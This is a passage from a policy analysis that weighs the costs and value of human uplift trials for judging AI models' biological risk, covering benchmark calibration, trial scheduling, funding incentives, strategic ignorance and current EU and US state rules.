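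## Studies that serve more than one model

A developer that puts the probability of danger at 60% will apply strong safeguards whatever the 80%/90% study finds, so the study has no value for that release. It may still be worth commissioning if it shows what benchmark scores mean, because the developer will have scores on the same benchmark for its later models.

Suppose the developer has a benchmark that it can't interpret, because nobody knows which scores go with danger. From the study, it learns which answers made a difference to participants, and it rescores the benchmark accordingly. The benchmark now detects 70% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. For a later release that starts at p = 0.15, this is worth

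0.15 × 0.70 × $170 million − 0.85 × 0.20 × $30 million = $12.8 million.

Three such releases gain $38 million from a $2 million study. If the benchmark is less accurate on newer models, detecting 60% of dangerous ones and clearing 70% of safe ones, each release gains about $7.7 million. Even then, the study covers its cost if it has at least a 9% chance of making the benchmark usable.

These figures are close to the best case, because 0.15 is the decision boundary, where information is worth most. The more accurate version of the benchmark is worth $6.5 million per release at p = 0.10, about $0.3 million at p = 0.05, and nothing above p = 0.32.

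If the current model is at 60%, the later releases that start at 15% are more likely to be smaller models, like the two GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI judged by their proxy scores. The next flagship will probably be more capable, so it should start higher. The flagship itself might start at 15% for the next capability threshold, but then the study must have collected evidence about that threshold. A developer that plans to release only models stronger than the one it already guards has little use for this kind of calibration.

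### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio uses the term "correlates of uplift" for benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. It adapted the term from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine works. To test protection directly, they must follow thousands of people until enough fall ill. Once they know which antibody level goes with protection, they can take blood samples from a much smaller group instead.

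Flu vaccines show why a correlate of protection is useful. Manufacturers change the strains in them almost every year and couldn't run a full trial each time. Researchers have long used one antibody level as a sign that a healthy adult has roughly half the usual risk of infection. The same level protects young children less well, so a correlate that holds in one group can mislead when applied to another.

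SecureBio would start from detailed records of how participants used AI. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another did not, researchers could check whether the two models also differ on a benchmark question about that mistake. If no benchmark covers it, they could write one. Developers could then run the test on every new model, including before release, for perhaps a tenth of the cost. SecureBio thinks a small number of good trials could be the basis for a much larger programme of cheap tests.

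One vaccine trial provides thousands of pairs of antibody levels and outcomes, one from each participant, whereas an AI trial provides one success rate for each model, or for a whole selection of models. With three models, a benchmark unrelated to uplift has a one in six chance of ranking them in the right order. If ten such benchmarks are independent of each other, there is an 84% chance that at least one will do so, and with four models the chance is still 35%. The problem is worse in practice because scores on most benchmarks rise from year to year, so if uplift rises too, nearly all of them will seem to track it.

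A developer therefore can't establish a 70% detection rate by comparing a handful of models. It has to examine single steps within the trial, where each participant supplies several observations. Active Site found differences easier to detect on single steps because success rates were closer to 50%, though a single step is a less direct measure of the danger.

Calibration can also fail because developers start to rely on it. SecureBio warns that once a benchmark affects decisions, a company could hold down its model's score while the underlying capability keeps growing.

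### What the Active Site transcripts show about newer models

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reported findings from the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one core task that begins with planning on a computer. Participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, and a suitable method, before doing any laboratory work.

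| People in the AI group (77 in all) | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person used in their last attempt and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. The original count had made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, because nearly everyone who requested materials was counted as having chosen correctly, and most then failed in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right.

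The recount suggests that bad advice, as well as poor laboratory skills, held the AI group back. Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41% success rate as an upper limit, because people who planned badly might also have failed in the laboratory with a good plan. If all 60 had had a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. If the 31 who planned badly had succeeded only half as often as the others, the figure would be 24%. In the internet group it was 18%. Better planning advice, if people followed it, could therefore have raised the AI group's success rate on this task from slightly below the internet group's to between 1.3 and 1.8 times as high.

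Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The mid-2025 models also did much worse on badly written prompts, which beginners often write.

A developer can test a new model by giving it the questions that participants asked in the old transcripts. If the model repeats the errors that caused people to fail, the trial's result probably still applies to it, at least for those steps. If it answers correctly, the old result no longer provides much reassurance. A developer that had lowered its probability of danger from 10% to 1.4% because of the trial would gain nothing from another 80%/90% study, but if the test leads it to return to 10%, the study again has a net benefit of $8.9 million.

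This method can't measure the new model's uplift. Once the new model gives a different answer, the participant would have asked something else, so the rest of the transcript no longer applies. A transcript also can't show whether the person would have believed the better answer and carried it out properly. Seventeen people in the AI group never requested materials, so better advice about which ones to choose would have helped them only if it also led them to make a request. The method is also biased, because researchers who replay known failures will notice the errors that a new model has stopped making more easily than the ones it has started making.

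A commenter on SecureBio's essay suggested using the trial's logs in this way. The commenter expected the analysis to require many assumptions and to produce useful case studies more than a clear answer, which seems about right.

In software, Amy Deng of METR examined whether 5,305 transcripts from METR's technical staff could replace an uplift trial. Deng aimed for an upper bound on the productivity gain. Transcripts have no control group, so they don't show whether anyone would have done the same work without AI, or how long it would have taken.

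### How often to repeat a trial

In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes a series of trials separate from any company's release schedule, ideally held every six months and more often over time. These would check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. SecureBio expects that researchers might manage a trial about once a year, but not for every model generation. The two disagree less than it appears, because Righetti is describing what he would like to see and SecureBio is describing what it thinks people can afford.

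The value of a second trial each year depends on how quickly the first one's calibration goes out of date. Suppose a developer has one release each quarter, at p = 0.15. In the first quarter after a trial, the benchmark detects 70% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. These figures fall to 60% and 70% in the second quarter and to 50% and 60% in the third, and by the fourth the benchmark is useless.

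| Trials a year | Value to later releases ($ million) | Price ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 2 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 4 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 8 | 43.0 |

The second trial adds $17.9 million of value for $2 million. The third and fourth together add $10.2 million for $4 million, so they are still worth running. If the calibration didn't age, one trial would provide the full $51 million and the others would add nothing. At this rate of ageing, a shortage of skilled staff is more likely than a shortage of money to limit the number of trials.

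A fixed schedule also doesn't account for what the last trial found. Another reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out that if one model gives people uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too. A finding of danger therefore carries over to later models in a way that a clearance does not. After a convincing report of danger, another novice trial for the same threshold would add little, and the developer would do better to test its safeguards. After a clearance, it is worth repeating the trial once new models stop making the errors that held the old ones back, whether that takes three months or 18.

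Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting and observe how new participants perform as new models come out. The team, the laboratory and most of the ethical approvals would stay in place. Medical researchers run similar "platform trials", in which they add and drop treatments without starting again.

A continuous trial would struggle to recruit enough people for each model. At the Active Site trial's average cost per participant, recruiting three people a week would cost about $1.9 million a year. If a developer released a model every month, each model would get about 13 participants, including any control group. Hong and colleagues needed about 75 in each group. On this budget, the trial could show a trend over a year or two, but it couldn't clear a particular model.

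The control group would also need new members continually. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people tested six months apart are hard to compare because the later ones are more familiar with AI. People who will work without AI are also getting harder to find, and METR expects the resulting bias in its software trials to grow as models improve. Its later pilot avoided this problem by giving every participant either an old model or a new one, but that design works only while the old model remains available. Some practitioners want AI companies to guarantee access to fixed versions of their models for as long as a study lasts. Longer access would also help with calibration, since nobody can run a new benchmark on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

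Repeating a study for each new model can be much cheaper in software. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes giving engineers the latest AI and a set of 50 tasks that take about an hour each, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. Using two or three engineers per task would double or triple that. The test compares the engineers' times with estimates of how long each task would take without AI, and those estimates are its weak point. Still, such a test could show that something had changed and that a proper trial was due. Laboratory work is harder to divide into one-hour tasks, and SecureBio considers tiny laboratory experiments "hardly better than anecdata".

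### Buying a study in stages

A developer can pay for a pilot first, then look at early results before committing the rest of the $2 million.

A pilot mostly protects against a bad design. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the chosen task is so hard that almost nobody completes it, which would make the study worthless. At p = 0.10, the full study's net benefit is then 0.7 × $10.9 million − $2 million = $5.6 million. A $200,000 pilot that reveals the flaw lets the developer cancel the study, which raises the net benefit to $6.0 million. If the developer can fix the task instead, the net benefit is $8.7 million. Most of the pilot's value comes from the chance to change the design, so the schedule should leave time for a redesign.

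An interim look lets the developer stop a study early. Suppose the developer splits the 80%/90% study into two halves that cost $1 million each, and that the study's estimates are normally distributed, as in the earlier comparison of cutoffs. After the first half, the developer updates the probability of danger and calculates what the second half would be worth. If the probability is below about 3% or above about 65%, the second half is worth less than $1 million, so the developer should stop. When the initial probability is 10%, this happens 45% of the time. The average price of the study falls to about $1.55 million, and the net benefit rises from $8.9 million to about $9.2 million.

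That gain is small, and it would be smaller in a real laboratory trial, where most of the cost is fixed. The better reason for an interim look is that it can shorten the delay. If the developer is holding back a release at a cost of $0.4 million a week, and each half of the study takes six weeks, the chance of stopping early saves another $1.1 million on average.

Participants need to start at different times, though. In the Active Site trial, everyone worked through the same eight weeks, so an analyst who looked at the main outcome after four weeks would have learned little. Running groups one after another solves this, but makes the study longer if it isn't stopped early. The analyst could instead look at results on early steps, if those predict the final outcome well.

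The developer should write down the stopping rule before anyone looks at the results. With conventional tests, someone who checks for significance at the 5% level five times during a study, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) presents a rule for studies in which an AI model scores each item and a person can check it afterwards. The researcher sets separate limits for false alarms and missed effects, and the method minimises the worst-case expected cost of data, AI scoring and human labels within those limits. It counts only the evidence that a human label adds to the AI score, so the same evidence isn't counted twice.

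### Combining cheap scores with expensive ones

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many cheap measurements with a few costly ones. In an expert-graded study, an AI grader would score every plan and experts would grade a random sample. The researcher takes the average AI score over all the plans and adds the average difference between the expert and AI scores (expert minus AI) on the sample. If the AI grader scores plans half a point too high, the second term removes that half point.

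The saving depends on the correlation r between the two sets of grades. If experts grade n of the N plans, the variance of the best such estimate is proportional to (1 − r²)/n + r²/N, compared with 1/n when only the expert grades are used.

Suppose a model working alone writes 300 plans, expert grading costs $600 a plan and AI grading costs $66. If r = 0.8, experts need to grade only 46 plans to match the precision of grading 100 without AI, and the total cost of grading falls from $60,000 to about $47,000. If r = 0.5, they need to grade 82 and the total rises to $69,000, so the AI grading costs more than it saves.

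Two refinements make better use of the budget. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses expensive grading only for items where it is "worth the cost", and stops when the money runs out. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a budget among several cheap graders and an expensive one. It can also handle more than one budget at once, which would suit a developer short of both money and time. Several AI graders add little delay because they can work in parallel.

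All of these methods require a developer to check last year's correction before applying it to a new model. The new model's plans may contain mistakes that the AI grader doesn't recognise, so experts have to grade some of them as well. This is affordable for written plans, at about $28,000 for 46. In a laboratory trial, the expensive measurement is one novice's eight weeks of work, and 46 of those would cost about $570,000.

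## Who gains from a study and who should pay

So far, the developer in the running example has counted harm to other people as its own loss. A real company bears only part of that harm. If someone used its model to start an epidemic, the company might face lawsuits and lose customers, but most of the loss would fall on people who had never used the model.

Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the harm. Its own H is $20 million, less than the $30 million cost of strong safeguards, so it would go without them even if it knew the model was dangerous. No result could change its decision, so the study is worth nothing to it. To society, the study is still worth $10.9 million at a 10% prior probability of danger, provided someone can make the developer act on the result. A government that can neither order safeguards nor pay for them also gains nothing from the study.

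If the developer bears a share *a* of the harm, the study is worth (16*a* − 5.1) million dollars to it, or nothing if that figure is negative.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Value of the study to the developer ($ million) | After the $2 million price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 10.9 | 8.9 |

The developer has a reason to pay for the study only if it bears more than about 44% of the harm. Governments can face a similar problem. A country that bears a quarter of both the harm and the cost of safeguards would value the study at $2.7 million, just above its price. A country that bears a tenth of both would value it at $1.1 million, which is below the price, and would hope that another country paid.

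When safeguards are cheaper, a developer may want a study that society doesn't need. If the safeguards cost $3.5 million, the study is worth about $1 million to a developer that bears a tenth of the harm. But the decision boundary for society is then below 2%, so the developer should apply the safeguards without waiting for a study.

### Results that everyone can use

A published result is a public good, meaning that one developer can use it without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to make any of them pay for it. Suppose five developers have similar models and each bears 40% of the harm from its own. The study is worth $1.3 million to each, so none will pay $2 million for it, although it is worth $6.5 million to the five together. Society would gain up to $54.5 million if the result applied equally to all five models and their harms didn't overlap. Even if the study were worth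 more to each developer than its price, each would do better to let another buy it.

Pooling the money is an obvious remedy, and Righetti suggests it in the essay for METR. The Active Site trial came close to doing this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of its three funders, and Hong and colleagues thank staff at six AI companies for help with its design and operations. If six companies had split the trial's price equally, each would have paid about $320,000.

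The companies that pay also have an interest in the answer. In the Active Site trial, funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The researchers blinded the assessors and registered the main outcome in advance. They lowered the success threshold for one task after the sessions had ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group. Such precautions make it hard for a funder to influence the answer, but they do less to stop a group of companies from avoiding a question that none of them wants to ask.

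Righetti also suggests that government AI safety institutes run the trials. A government bears more of the harm than any company, and it can use a result that is too sensitive to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues want these institutes to keep secure registers of planned studies and combine results from different developers. They also want funders to offer small, fast grants when a model shows an unexpected jump in ability.

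If skilled staff are scarcer than money, as Righetti argues, an institute's hiring matters more than its trial budget. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's AI code of practice praise the UK's AI Security Institute for attracting leading specialists with salaries that are unusually high for government, and they want the EU AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Public laboratory studies by governments have so far been small, and the one at Los Alamos had ten participants.

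### What the laws require

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for human studies, but it doesn't require them. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The European Commission would begin to enforce the act in August 2026, according to the same overview. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the institute also hosts, signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art. The chapter lists human uplift studies as an example method alongside benchmarks and simulations, so a company can comply without running one. The code also allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, which supports trying a cheap proxy first.

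The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The 12-week study in the running example would take 60.

Signatories could benefit indirectly from a good study under some of the code's provisions. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests, so stronger evidence might justify a smaller margin. A model that has passed a full assessment can also serve as a reference for others. If a later model scores no higher on simple benchmarks, and the company has no other reason to expect more risk, the company can skip outside evaluation. However, signatories can get the same benefits from automated evidence.

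The code may do more for studies that someone else pays for. A developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the exemption for similarly safe models. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before or when they release a new model, but it does not require human studies. The law excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without a foundation model, the broad type of AI model it regulates. An uplift study with an internet-only group tests something close to this, but the law offers no reward for running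 one. Because developers must follow their own frameworks, a promise there to run human studies would become binding, which could also make companies reluctant to include one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly rely on such frameworks to hold companies accountable. The companies therefore decide how much those laws can require of them on human studies.

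Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model. The requirements summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) include a framework that addresses third-party evaluations, summaries of risk assessments and yearly independent audits, but no human studies. The audits check whether a developer complies with the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor might find that a company had not run a study it promised, but the auditor would not run the study. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks both California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act, so New York probably doesn't require human studies either.

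Requiring a human study of every model would waste money, since for many models no result would change the action taken. A law could instead impose the precautionary rule described earlier, with its 5% limit. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm would then have to spend $30 million if it ran no study. With a study, its expected loss would be $5.5 million, so the study would be worth $24.5 million to the developer, compared with nothing without the law.

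Such a law would also give the developer a reason to prefer a lenient study, such as one that detects only 60% of dangerous models but wrongly flags just 2% of safe ones. A clearance from that study would still bring the probability that the model is dangerous below 5%. The developer would save another $2.4 million on average, while society would lose $1.2 million. The regulator should therefore have to approve the study's design, or choose who runs it, even if the developer pays.

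### When a developer would rather not know

A study's result can have negative value to the organisation that holds it. Suppose the developer normally bears a tenth of the harm, but a court would make it bear half if a study reported danger and it then released the model without strong safeguards. Without a study, the developer expects to lose $2 million. With a study, it would buy the safeguards after a report of danger to avoid the larger liability, and its expected loss would rise to $5.5 million. Even a free study would leave it $3.5 million worse off, although society would gain $10.9 million.

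Liability that depends only on what a developer knew discourages testing, because it gives the developer a reason to avoid information that would be costly to have. This is called strategic ignorance. If the court instead made this developer pay for half the harm whether or not it had run a study, the study would be worth $2.9 million to the developer. Liability therefore encourages testing when it depends on what a developer could reasonably have found out.

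California's law bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. A company that called its model safe would find it hard to use this exemption if it had a report of danger, and might find it easier if it had never studied the risk.

Bad publicity can have the same effect. The study has a 17% chance of reporting danger, so a $64 million loss of sales after such a report would cancel the study's value, even for a developer that bears all the harm. Much of the lost business would go to rivals, including any that had tested nothing.

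A study's results could harm society mainly by helping attackers. A 1% chance that publication led to another $1 billion of harm would cost $10 million on average, more than the study's net benefit. This is a reason to give sensitive findings to a government privately, but not to avoid the study.

### Missing numbers

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four have no published sample size, and only OpenAI's has publicly available data. Four have no numerical result, and in all four the developer reported no significant effect. A reader can't tell whether AI made no difference in those studies or they were too small to detect a difference. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but the companies may also have thought that a null result needed less explanation. OpenAI and RAND did publish numbers for their null results.

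Two of the four studies without numbers were Meta's studies of its Llama 3 models. One was about planning chemical or biological attacks, and the other gave 62 of the company's own volunteers a hacking challenge. Llama 4's model card doesn't support reviewers' later claim that Meta also ran a novice trial on that model without reporting numbers. The card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025), mentions only "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of whether the model could help people attack with chemical or biological weapons. It describes no participants or control group, and gives no result. Meta may have run a human study, but the description fits automated tests equally well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' reporting, appears to rate Meta's as having minimal detail and no quantitative results. The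 lack of detail is serious because Meta published the model's weights and can't recall them.

Selective reporting can make even accurate studies misleading. Suppose a developer runs five small studies, each as accurate as the one in the example and with unrelated errors, and publishes only one that finds the model safe. A reader who thinks it was the only study will put the probability of danger at 2.4%, when it is about 7%. If the safeguards cost $10 million instead of $30 million, they would be worth using above a probability of 5%, so the reader would wrongly decide to skip them.

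*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about their evaluations, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard would help readers judge the tests that a company describes. Revealing the tests that the company leaves out requires registering each study before it starts, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. Under the EU code's stronger rule, signatories must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. A company could still avoid an unwelcome result by not commissioning the study.

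### Studies meant to persuade someone else

Some people pay for studies to convince others of something they themselves already believe. Suppose a charity puts the probability of danger at 60%, while a government with the power to order safeguards puts it at 5%. No result of the 80%/90% study would change the charity's view that the model needs safeguards. But a report of danger would raise the government's estimate to 30%, enough for it to order safeguards. The study is worth $80 million by the charity's estimate.

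If the government started at 20% instead, it would order safeguards without a study and drop them after a clearance. The charity would then expect the study to do $9.6 million of harm. Campaigners can therefore have as much reason as companies not to want a study, and a funder should ask whether it would still want one if it expected the opposite result. Righetti reports that the result of the Active Site trial did lead several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

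Some campaigners doubt that such results persuade governments. They argue that lawmakers know too little about advanced AI to interpret a finding, and that it will change nothing unless it comes with a specific policy and a way to enforce it. Others reply that experts and developers also use the results. Righetti thinks more trials are needed but accepts part of the criticism, because policymakers want a yes-or-no answer and scientific studies often can't provide one.

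In the example with the sceptical government, the study would cover its price if there were at least a 2.5% chance that the government would act on a report of danger. That low threshold relies on the charity's own 60% estimate, which may be too high. To check whether the government would act, the charity can ask officials beforehand what result would change their decision. If they can't name one, the money would probably do more good elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that regulators require a review whenever measured uplift passes a set level, so a result would have consequences without anyone having to persuade an official.

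### Waiting together

If all developers waited for the same study, none would lose customers to a rival's new model, so companies that would never wait alone might agree to wait together. But antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

The risk of a lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against a joint wait, and perhaps even against publicly supporting one.

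Companies would commit to much less by funding a study together than by agreeing to delay releases until it finishes. They supported the Active Site trial without stopping their releases. For another study, they could share the cost, receive the result at the same time and decide separately what to do, but each would still be under the same pressure to release first. A minimum wait set by law would relieve that pressure without an agreement between competitors, and would also apply to companies that would have refused to join one.
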